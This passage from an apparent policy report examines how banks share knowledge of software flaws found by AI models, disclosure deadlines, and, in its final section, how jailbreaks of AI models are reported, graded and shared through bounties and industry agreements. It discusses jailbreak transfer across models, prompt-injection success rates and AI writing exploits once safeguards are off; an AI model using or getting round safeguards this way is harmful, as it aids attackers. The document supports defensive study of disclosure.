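In Varian's model, firms benefit from each other's effort automatically, but a bank that finds a flaw must decide whether to share what it knows. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) studied that decision in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, using a model of two firms that each protect one set of information, such as customer records. Each firm wants to minimise its security spending plus its expected loss from a breach. The loss is a fixed amount, whatever happens to the other firm. A firm's own spending makes a breach less likely, and so does any security work the other firm shares with it. Sharing neither costs nor benefits the sender directly.

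If an industry body can force the firms to share, each spends the same as before or less, and each has lower total costs. In the simplest version, shared work is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. Suppose two firms would each spend $90,000 without sharing, and both must now share half their work. Each cuts its spending to $60,000, gets $30,000 worth of protection from the other, and is as safe as before.

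In other versions, sharing can make a firm more or less secure. In one numerical example, a firm responds to shared information by cutting its security spending by about 8%, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses from a breach.

If the firms in the model can choose how much to share, they share nothing. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices that neither firm would change on its own. A firm that shares lets its partner spend less on security, which leaves the partner with less to share. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. To set the subsidy correctly, the industry body would have to know every member's potential losses and chance of a breach, which banks would be reluctant to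 reveal.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Customers are more willing to buy from a firm that invests in security or receives security information from its competitor. But shared information could leak and drive customers away. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the benefits outweigh this risk when firms share little, but not when they share everything.

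Under these assumptions, both firms share some information but never all of it. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does too, whereas the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model respond to shared information by cutting back. Larger firms and firms in more competitive markets have a stronger incentive to share. Part of the reason is that helping a competitor become more attractive lets it raise its prices, and the firm that helped can then raise its own, which is less welcome to customers. If a competitor's sharing reduced demand for a firm's products instead of increasing it, neither firm would share anything.

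Neither model quite fits a bank with Mythos. Few depositors know whether their bank tells its rivals about flaws, so sharing probably attracts few customers. But Gordon and colleagues leave out that members of a real sharing group deal with each other repeatedly and can exclude those who never contribute. A bank that scans its own systems also pays for the search whether or not it shares, so telling others about a flaw costs it relatively little extra.

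The bank may have other reasons to keep quiet. A lawyer warned in July that giving information about flaws to Gold Eagle, a new US government cybersecurity hub for banks, could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Glasswing also began with contractual rules that required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets themselves. Quartz reported that Anthropic changed the rules in May to let partners share findings, tools and code with outsiders if they followed responsible-disclosure practices. The new rules did not oblige anyone to share.

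A supervisor therefore has good reason to ask for more sharing than banks would choose. In Gordon and colleagues' model, however, sharing always reduces costs but can leave a firm less secure. A supervisor who wants safer banks also has to make sure that they don't neglect their own defences when rivals help them.

### A flaw in a payment library

Suppose a bank with access to a restricted model finds a flaw in a software library that reads incoming payment messages. The flaw is in an optional feature that reads attachments, and an attacker could use it to take over a bank's payment server by sending a specially written message. Forty other banks use the library, and only its maker can repair it.

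The bank that finds the flaw tells the maker at once, and the maker takes 20 days to release a patch. A bank with no warning then needs 10 days to test and install it, while a bank that has had time to prepare needs three. The finder can tell only the maker, or it can also warn the other banks on the second day. If it warns them, it can send the full technical details or just advise them to switch off the feature and prepare for an urgent patch.

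If only the maker knows, all 40 banks are exposed for 30 days, or 1,200 bank-days. If the finder sends only the advice, 30 banks switch the feature off as soon as they receive it. The other 10 cannot do without the feature and remain exposed until day 23, so the total falls to 290. If the finder sends full details, five of those 10 banks can, by day five, build a filter that blocks malicious messages, which reduces the total to 200.

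| What the finder does | Exposed bank-days | Other banks that know the flaw's details |
|---|---|---|
| Tells only the maker | 1,200 | 0 |
| Also tells peers how to reduce exposure | 290 | 0 |
| Also gives peers full details | 200 | 40 |

*Results of the example before the patch is installed. All the figures are invented.*

The advice alone removes about three-quarters of the exposure. Sharing the full details removes another 90 bank-days but gives 40 more banks enough information to write an exploit, and any of them could leak it. Even the advice shows an attacker which part of the library to examine.

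Different assumptions can change the answer. If banks cannot switch the feature off, advice only helps them prepare for the patch, and total exposure is 920 bank-days. Technical details would be much more valuable in that case to any bank able to build a filter. If criminals are already using the flaw, banks need to know right away what an attack looks like. Some banks may also refuse to switch off part of their payment system without knowing why. In every case, the maker should hear about the flaw first, as with any flaw in a supplier's product.

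### Evidence that banks have shared

The main evidence that large US banks have helped smaller ones is the Reuters report of 12 May, carried by CNA. Several unnamed sources said the larger banks were helping to inform smaller banks without Mythos, so that the smaller banks could prepare their systems. One person said the big banks had been sharing data on their findings.

The report does not name any bank that sent or received information, or say whether the information described particular flaws or general lessons. Quartz (2026) wrote that findings were going to community and regional banks, but it was retelling the Reuters story, so it is not independent confirmation. Glasswing's original confidentiality rules make it somewhat more likely that early exchanges covered general lessons. Some sharing probably took place, but there is no public evidence that it prevented an attack or led a small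 bank to fix a particular flaw.

The evidence that banks got help from suppliers is firmer, because two large European banks described it publicly. A spokesperson for ING, the largest bank in the Netherlands, told S&P Global (2026) that the bank did not have Mythos but was working with some of the technology companies in Glasswing on "immediate compensating controls". Compensating controls are measures that reduce the danger from a flaw that has not been fixed. UBS, the Swiss bank, was in close contact with technology partners that were testing the model, and its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said it would be able to take the necessary steps to protect its assets. Both banks had an interest in sounding well prepared, and neither said what it had learned.

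Banks can also write this kind of help into their supplier contracts, which makes them less dependent on competitors' goodwill. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*, Chabria, an adviser at ThoughtLinks, recommended that banks outside Glasswing make sure their suppliers were legally and technically able to send early alerts as well as patches.

### What small firms can use

Some community bank leaders said they would rely on industry groups and big banks as "canaries in the coal mine", according to ProSight, a US financial industry association. This is free riding, but it is sensible if the large banks search software that small banks also use and pass on what they find. A warning does not help a small bank that lacks the staff to act on it. Even Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors to help some 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws found by Mythos and other models (Faridi, 2026,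 *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*).

Giving every small bank the model would not solve this problem. One of Reuters' sources said that smaller banks lacked the computing power to use it and would also have to pay for it. Even the security company CrowdStrike spent a full weekend working out how to use Mythos before it began looking for flaws, according to its executive Adam Meyers. He said that using the model well required "a whole methodology". A small bank given a long list of raw findings would need much the same expertise to tell which were real.

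The best reply is that a large bank or a supplier can do most of this work once and send out the result. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of dealing with flaws into five parts:

- generating candidate reports
- checking whether they are real
- proving how much harm they could do
- preparing a fix with tests
- reviewing the fix and releasing it

AI makes the first part much cheaper, so the scarce and valuable product is a well-tested fix with evidence that it is needed.

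Suppose a large bank sends 100 unverified reports to 50 small banks, and each report takes two hours to check. If every small bank checks every report, they spend 10,000 hours in total. If the large bank or the software's maker checks the reports first, this takes 200 hours, and the small banks receive only the reports that matter. Instructions for a safer setting can also help other banks if they use the same product in a similar way. But a repair to one bank's unusual combination of old systems may be useless to another bank, or even break something.

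Small banks already get many of their fixes from suppliers. FIS, which makes software for banks, has begun releasing security patches every month and is more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity, according to *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026). Clients may still wait weeks for a fix unless FIS also issues urgent patches between the monthly releases.

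When an urgent patch arrives, a small bank with a few systems and a short chain of command may well approve it faster than a large bank with thousands of systems to test. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in the US, told American Banker that his bank could not compete with JPMorgan on security spending but could compete on "speed of decision-making". That speed helps most with systems the bank runs itself, because if a core provider runs the bank's accounts, the provider decides when to install the patch.

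## The argument for secrecy, and how long it should last

Each person who knows about an unpatched flaw could leak it to an attacker, by accident or for money. That is the main argument for telling only the software's maker and keeping quiet until it has released a patch. But secrecy protects users only until attackers find the flaw themselves, and AI models are making such discoveries more likely. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced that they would keep the flaws they find secret for less time.

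### The 90-day convention

Coordinated disclosure dates from the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to computer emergencies, according to Aspen Digital. By convention, the finder of a flaw now publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. Anthropic followed this convention in Project Glasswing. It would publish the full details around day 65 if the software's maker released a patch on day 20, and could publish on day 90 if there was still no patch.

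The 90 days give the maker time to write a patch, and the 45 days give users time to install it. The deadline also puts pressure on a maker that might otherwise leave its customers at risk for years. OpenAI puts less pressure on makers. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default, because the company expects its models to find more complex flaws that may take longer to fix. OpenAI can still publish if it sees a public interest in doing so.

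Anthropic has not kept strictly to its 90-day deadline for revealing flaws. In June the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had not revealed ten flaws that were past the deadline, and that another 168 would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that were overdue. It had some reason to be lenient, since several maintainers had said they were short of time and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Publishing on schedule would have exposed users of software whose maintainers could not keep up, but maintainers who expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

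### What a patch gives away

The wait after a patch made sense when attackers needed weeks to work out what the patch had fixed. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch.

Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 18 Firefox flaws within 40 minutes, close to Elderson's estimate of perhaps 30 minutes. It took up to six hours to trigger 18 of the 21 Windows flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200. Its eight Firefox exploits took roughly 12 hours in all.

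Keeping Mythos Preview restricted does not remove this threat. With its safeguards turned off, Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, triggered 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws and wrote exploits for two. It wrote no complete exploit for Windows.

Two other results come from outside the AI companies. Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, went from a patch to an exploit in 30 minutes, according to the news site The Decoder. *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, a post by the blogger valmarelox, described a system that wrote exploits for published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes for about $1 each. The system attacked vulnerable test programs that it had built itself, which was probably much easier than breaking into a well-defended browser.

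If an attacker can learn about a flaw from its patch within an hour, waiting another month to publish the details mainly keeps defenders from seeing them. Project Zero, the Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gave this reason for abolishing its waiting period on 13 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The team now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit instantly, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". It also thinks the delay can give users a false sense of secrecy, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

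Anthropic announced its own changes three days later but kept a 30-day wait after a patch, to give users time to install it. The two companies' choices make sense against different attackers, because published details save little time for a criminal with a model like Mythos but could save a lot for one with only a weak model.

| | Rule for most of 2026 | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days, from 1 January 2027 |
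| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days, from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, wait after a patch | About 45 days | 30 days, from 1 January 2027 |
| Project Zero, all flaws | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, and 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Project Zero, extra time after a patch | 30 days | None, from November 2026 |

*Time before each company publishes the details of a flaw. Anthropic's new periods apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.*

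Both companies make exceptions. Anthropic may give 14 more days to a maker that is making progress on a fix. When attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days, with seven more if the maker is working on a fix and asks for time. If a maker does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. For software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree a timetable with the maker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

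Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could push them to fix flaws reported by Google before more serious ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. In May Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This suggests 30 days is often enough, though the average presumably covers only flaws maintainers had already fixed, and most reports were still pending.

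Researchers can also warn users about a flaw without publishing the details. From July 2025, Project Zero announced within a week of each report which company and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about this. A bank that reads such a notice can prepare for an urgent patch, but an attacker also learns which product to search. That hint is more useful to an attacker with a model that can search the product quickly.

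### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

During an embargo, someone has to decide who besides the software's maker may know about the flaw. Anthropic said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), but that partners' signed agreements included the confidentiality terms they had asked for, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

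In mid-May Anthropic began sending partners looser terms. On 18 May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the company's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. His letter cannot have prompted the change, because partners had started to receive the new terms the week before, according to Quartz (2026). But Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that critics had already argued that the old terms left smaller organisations exposed.

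Partners may now share what they learn with:

- security teams at other companies
- industry bodies
- regulators and other government agencies
- maintainers of open-source software
- journalists
- the public

Glasswing partners may also say that they belong to the programme. They decide what to share, within the norms of responsible disclosure. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, those norms mean allowing reasonable time for a patch and limiting details that an attacker could use. On that reading, a bank can tell a rival how it scans its own code, but it should not send an exploit for an unpatched flaw to the rival, let alone to a newspaper.

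When the ECB met banks on 26 May, these contracts should therefore no longer have prevented JPMorgan Chase from sharing practical lessons. It is harder to say whether it should also have told other banks about unpatched flaws.

### A model of leaks and rediscovery

An invented example shows when telling more firms helps. Suppose 1,000 firms run a program with a flaw, and its maker needs 13 weeks (about 90 days) to release a patch. Whoever finds the flaw tells *k* of the firms. Those firms protect themselves at once, but each has a 0.2% chance of leaking the flaw to attackers. Attackers may also find it on their own, with probability *r* each week. If attackers learn of the flaw either way, every firm the finder did not tell is exposed.

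Attackers stay ignorant only if none of the *k* firms leaks the flaw, which has probability 0.998^*k*, and if they also fail to find it in all 13 weeks, which has probability (1 − *r*)^13. The expected number of exposed firms is therefore

(1 − 0.998^*k* × (1 − *r*)^13) × (1,000 − *k*)

| Firms told | *r* = 2%, 13 weeks | *r* = 10%, 13 weeks | *r* = 10%, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231 | 746 | 344 |
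| 50 | 289 | 732 | 386 |
| 200 | 388 | 664 | 448 |

*Expected number of exposed firms. The last column replaces 13 weeks with four.*

If attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw each week, they have a 23% chance of finding it within the 13 weeks. Telling 200 firms protects those firms but raises the chance that attackers learn of the flaw to 48%, so more firms are exposed on average. If the weekly chance is 10%, attackers will probably find the flaw even if no firms are told. Telling 200 firms then protects those firms and raises the chance that attackers learn of the flaw only from 75% to 83%.

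Telling the first firm does more good than harm only if the weekly rate is above about 8%. Even below that rate, telling enough firms can reduce the number exposed. At 2%, the expected number exposed peaks at about 405 when the finder tells around 300 firms, then falls below 231 again once the finder tells about 720. Telling a large minority is the worst choice because many firms could leak the information while many others can still be attacked.

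This result depends heavily on the assumption that firms can protect themselves as soon as they are told. If only half of them can, telling 200 firms at a weekly rate of 10% leaves about 747 exposed, no better than telling nobody. If none can, the number rises to 830. A finder should therefore start by telling the firms that can switch off the faulty feature or block an attack.

If each firm has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, telling either 50 or 200 firms is worse than telling none, even at the 10% rate. The finder can reduce this risk by choosing careful firms or by sending advice that leaves out the details of the flaw.

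The case for warning users depends heavily on how many there are. If only 40 banks run the program, a leak can harm few others, and telling the first bank helps once the weekly rate of rediscovery is above about 0.6%. Warning the users of specialised banking software is therefore easier to justify than warning all the users of a popular operating system.

A shorter embargo can also restore the case for secrecy, because attackers have less time to find the flaw. If the maker needs only four weeks, telling nobody is the best of the three choices even at the 10% rate. Telling the first firm would help only if the rate reached about 24% a week. But this assumes that the patch is ready after four weeks. If Anthropic publishes a flaw after 30 days and its maker has no patch, attackers can read about it while every user is still exposed.

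### How often attackers find the same flaw

Estimates of the rediscovery rate from before today's AI models were far below 8% a week. RAND estimated in 2017 that other people would publicly discover about 5.7% of a collection of unknown flaws within a year. That year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied reports of flaws in browsers and other software, and estimated that a second person found 15% to 20% of them within a year. If the chance is the same every week, these estimates imply weekly rates of about 0.1% to 0.4%.

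At those rates, secrecy is clearly better in the example with 1,000 firms. Telling the first firm would help only if the rate were almost 20 times the higher estimate, and at that rate attackers would find nearly 99% of such flaws within a year. In the example with 40 banks, a rate of 1% a week would be enough.

AI models have probably raised the rate of rediscovery, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much. Anthropic wrote in November that it was "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gave no figure. Project Zero likewise said that several people, including criminals, were now more likely to find the same flaw. On its public dashboard, Anthropic includes flaws that someone else had already reported in its count of valid findings, but it does not show how many there are, which would be one of the most useful numbers it could publish.

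Some individual cases support this. According to The Decoder, Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop that eleven people found within six weeks. One case is weak evidence about the average flaw, and people are more likely to write about a flaw with eleven finders than one with a single finder. Cloudflare, which tested Mythos Preview on its own systems, found that other frontier models identified some of the same flaws but could not finish turning them into exploits. An attacker might therefore find a flaw long before being able to use it.

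None of these figures directly measures what attackers find. Researchers report flaws to get credit or payment, but criminals and spies keep them secret. The real rate could be higher than the older studies suggest, even without AI.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's private data, such as passwords. Project Zero reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders had begun to work out the problem from changes to the Linux operating system, so the companies ended the seven-month embargo early and published on 3 January.

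During that time, chip makers worked on fixes with large companies that made operating systems or ran cloud services. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws only when everyone else did, and had to protect their customers in a hurry. In February 2018 Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the flaws became public either, because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them.

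A long embargo was easier to defend for Spectre and Meltdown than for most software flaws. The fixes involved processors, operating systems and browsers, and publishing after 90 days would have exposed billions of devices before the fixes were ready. Nobody has shown that attackers used the flaws during the embargo, though such attacks leave few traces. Project Zero made an exception to its deadline in this case, and it will still consider extra time for hardware flaws under its new policy, according to Help Net Security.

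Keeping everyone else uninformed until the last day is harder to defend. Only a few companies could write the fixes, so it made sense to tell them first. But once the fixes were nearly ready, smaller cloud companies and government agencies needed time to plan how to install them. A warning a few weeks before publication, with a date and a list of affected products, would have given them that time without explaining how to carry out the attack. Even that warning would carry more risk today, since a model could help outsiders understand the Linux changes sooner.

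### The firm's own reasons for silence

A bank may stay silent even when a warning would make others safer. It may worry that the warning could be used against it in a lawsuit, break competition law if shared with rivals, reveal customers' information, or make customers lose confidence in the bank.

In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with many of the legal worries. It encourages companies to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other and the government, but does not require them to. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act protects companies in several ways:

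- They are exempt from antitrust liability for sharing cybersecurity information with other companies.
- They are protected from some claims over monitoring their own systems or disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- They do not lose trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing.
- Members of the public cannot use freedom of information laws to get what they share.
- Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

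Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the Act also overrides conflicting state laws, which matters to a bank that operates in many states. These protections partly address a lawyer's warning that sharing flaws with Gold Eagle, the government's cybersecurity hub, could lead to trouble with regulators or in court. They do not excuse a bank that knew about a flaw and failed to fix it.

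As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire on 11 December. It first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress restored it that November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, renewed it retroactively on 3 February, and extended it in September to the current date. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

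The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the meantime, another short extension probably depends on a new government funding law. Negotiators were still discussing such a law in early December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*.

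Another lapse might not stop much sharing. The autumn 2025 lapse seems to have had little practical effect, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, as it did. But they may be more cautious about newer arrangements such as Gold Eagle, which industry groups say depends on the law's protections.

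The Act's exemption covers only US antitrust law. If JPMorgan Chase's subsidiary in Frankfurt shares a finding with an Italian bank, it also has to consider EU competition law, though Article 45 of DORA offers some reassurance. A bank can reduce the risk further by sharing only technical facts and leaving out prices and purchasing plans.

Customer confidentiality is usually easier to protect. A description of a flaw in a payment program need not mention any customer or payment. After an attack, the bank can describe the attacker's method without naming the victims. Another bank rarely needs customers' account details to find the same flaw.

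A bank that discloses flaws may lose its customers' confidence, and no law can prevent that. But it can report a flaw to the software's maker, or ask an industry group to pass on a warning without naming the bank. Some Glasswing partners have spoken openly. According to Quartz, Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla both credited Mythos with finding far more flaws than they could have found by their usual methods. Those companies make software and could present the findings as improvements to their products, which would be harder for a bank announcing hundreds of flaws in its payment systems.

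## Sharing knowledge of jailbreaks

A bank that finds a flaw in payment software can often protect other banks by warning them before a patch is ready. Warning them about a jailbreak in an AI model helps much less, because usually only the model's developer can fix it. In 2026, financial regulators have written at length about software flaws but have hardly mentioned jailbreaks. Most knowledge of jailbreaks is therefore shared through voluntary arrangements, many of them run by AI developers.

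### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A software maker fixes a flaw by changing particular lines of code, which stops the old exploit from working. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so there may be no such lines to change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to pin down than software flaws but can be easy to exploit. The developer can retrain the model or its classifiers, but this usually only makes a jailbreak less likely to work. Anthropic's repair in June, for example, did not stop Amazon's technique every time.

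Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none was as safe under jailbreak attack as in normal use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has similarly concluded that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection entirely, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads (ADS Advance, *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, 2025).

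It is hard to say when an embargo should end if there is no definite fix. A variant of a jailbreak may still work months after the developer has blocked the original, which is a reason to withhold the working method from the public for longer than the details of a software flaw. But developers have good reason to share the method with each other, because examples of attacks help them train classifiers.

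A jailbreak found in one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation that tests models for developers and governments, ran the same attacks against four frontier models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. A method that fails against one model can therefore succeed against another, and an attacker can move to the weaker one. Whoever finds a jailbreak should tell every developer whose model may be affected, including competitors. Early publication is also more dangerous when several models may be affected, because some of their developers may be slow to respond.

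The seriousness of a jailbreak is hard to grade. Software companies commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws, but AI developers had no agreed equivalent when the US government acted against Fable 5 in June. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), on which each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The grade depends on four scores:

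- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, its grade is 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library that became public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Doing the same today would get a 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw, so a jailbreak's grade can fall even if the model stays the same.

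The grader may raise the calculated grade, for example if the developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon, but may not lower it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which also considers capability gains, scope and ease of use.

Grading works better if more than one party can reproduce the jailbreak, since the developer has an interest in a low grade and a competitor may prefer a high one. This is a reason to share the method with a few independent testers. Everyone else needs only the grade, which customers and governments can use to judge how serious the jailbreak is without the method being revealed to attackers.

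Finally, the developer usually fixes a jailbreak on its own servers, so users have no patch to install. Most customers therefore have no use for the details, and sharing the method with them adds risk.

Two kinds of user do need a warning. A bank that has built a customer chatbot on the model may want to restrict what the chatbot can do until the developer responds. A company that runs its own copy of a model with public weights cannot count on the developer to protect it. Such models also tend to be easier to manipulate. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Even these users mostly need to know which model is affected and what protection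 to add, and a warning can include both without revealing the jailbreak.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement for sharing jailbreaks between competitors is an agreement signed in March 2025 by the members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, sets out three categories of information that the agreement covers.

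*Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* are ways to undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. For example, a member might describe a group that is trying to break in. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

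The first category covers flaws in AI models, not the software flaws that banks look for. The agreement might still cover a model's ability to find software flaws, as a capability of concern.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards, test models or prepare for incidents. Google could train a filter on a jailbreak that Anthropic sent it, but presumably could not use it to persuade Anthropic's customers to switch to Google. The Forum also built legal and technical protections for intellectual property and against antitrust violations. These limits make it easier for companies to tell competitors about their own weaknesses.

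The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. In May it said the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

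Neither account states how many jailbreaks were exchanged, which companies contributed them, or how quickly the recipients acted. The Forum does not describe even one anonymized case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or some free ride.

The membership also doesn't include every frontier AI company. In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, can learn from the other members, but SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, was not among the six. The Forum said in February that it wanted to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. If it succeeds, the companies that would learn the most may have little to offer in return.

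### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum distinguishes *information sharing*, a continuing and usually voluntary exchange meant to prevent harm, from incident reporting and incident response. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition, and the law often requires it. *Incident response* is containing the harm and recovering from it.

OpenAI would be sharing information if it found a jailbreak during a test and sent it to Anthropic, which then discovered that the same method works on Claude. If criminals later used the method to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer whose model they used might have to submit an incident report. Blocking the criminals' accounts and retraining a classifier would be part of the developer's incident response.

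Combining these activities can make each interfere with the others. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if what they say in a sharing group triggers a legal duty to report. It also points out that requiring reports does not provide the staff to handle them, and that short deadlines can make reports unreliable. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its members would have to comply with such duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. But the warning is reasonable, since a company that expects a penalty for an early, uncertain finding will probably wait until it is sure before sharing it.

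### Bounties, public programmes and government tests

People outside the Forum can report some jailbreaks directly to developers, who may pay them through a *bounty programme*. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers must apply, and those accepted receive free access to a test model and a set of harmful biological questions that the jailbreak must get it to answer. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and they may never discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

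In the summer, Anthropic opened a separate programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It does not pay, but anyone can report without signing an NDA. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | What it covers | Who can report | May the finder tell others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Members exchange information in confidence, for safety and security uses |
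| Anthropic's safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological dangers | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Anyone | Yes, including other developers, but must agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | No, an NDA covers all findings |

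*Routes for reporting jailbreaks in mid-2026.*

British authorities have encouraged programmes of this kind. In September 2025 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on whether methods for handling software flaws could also work for AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they considered two types of programme, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Their advice drew partly on AISI's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

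The two agencies wanted each programme to have a clear scope and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also thought developers should deal with known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies warned of the work of sorting through reports, and said that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity, what to offer participants, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

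Government testers can examine models more closely than the public can. In *red-teaming*, testers act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises work that Anthropic and OpenAI made public in October 2025. Both companies had given AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

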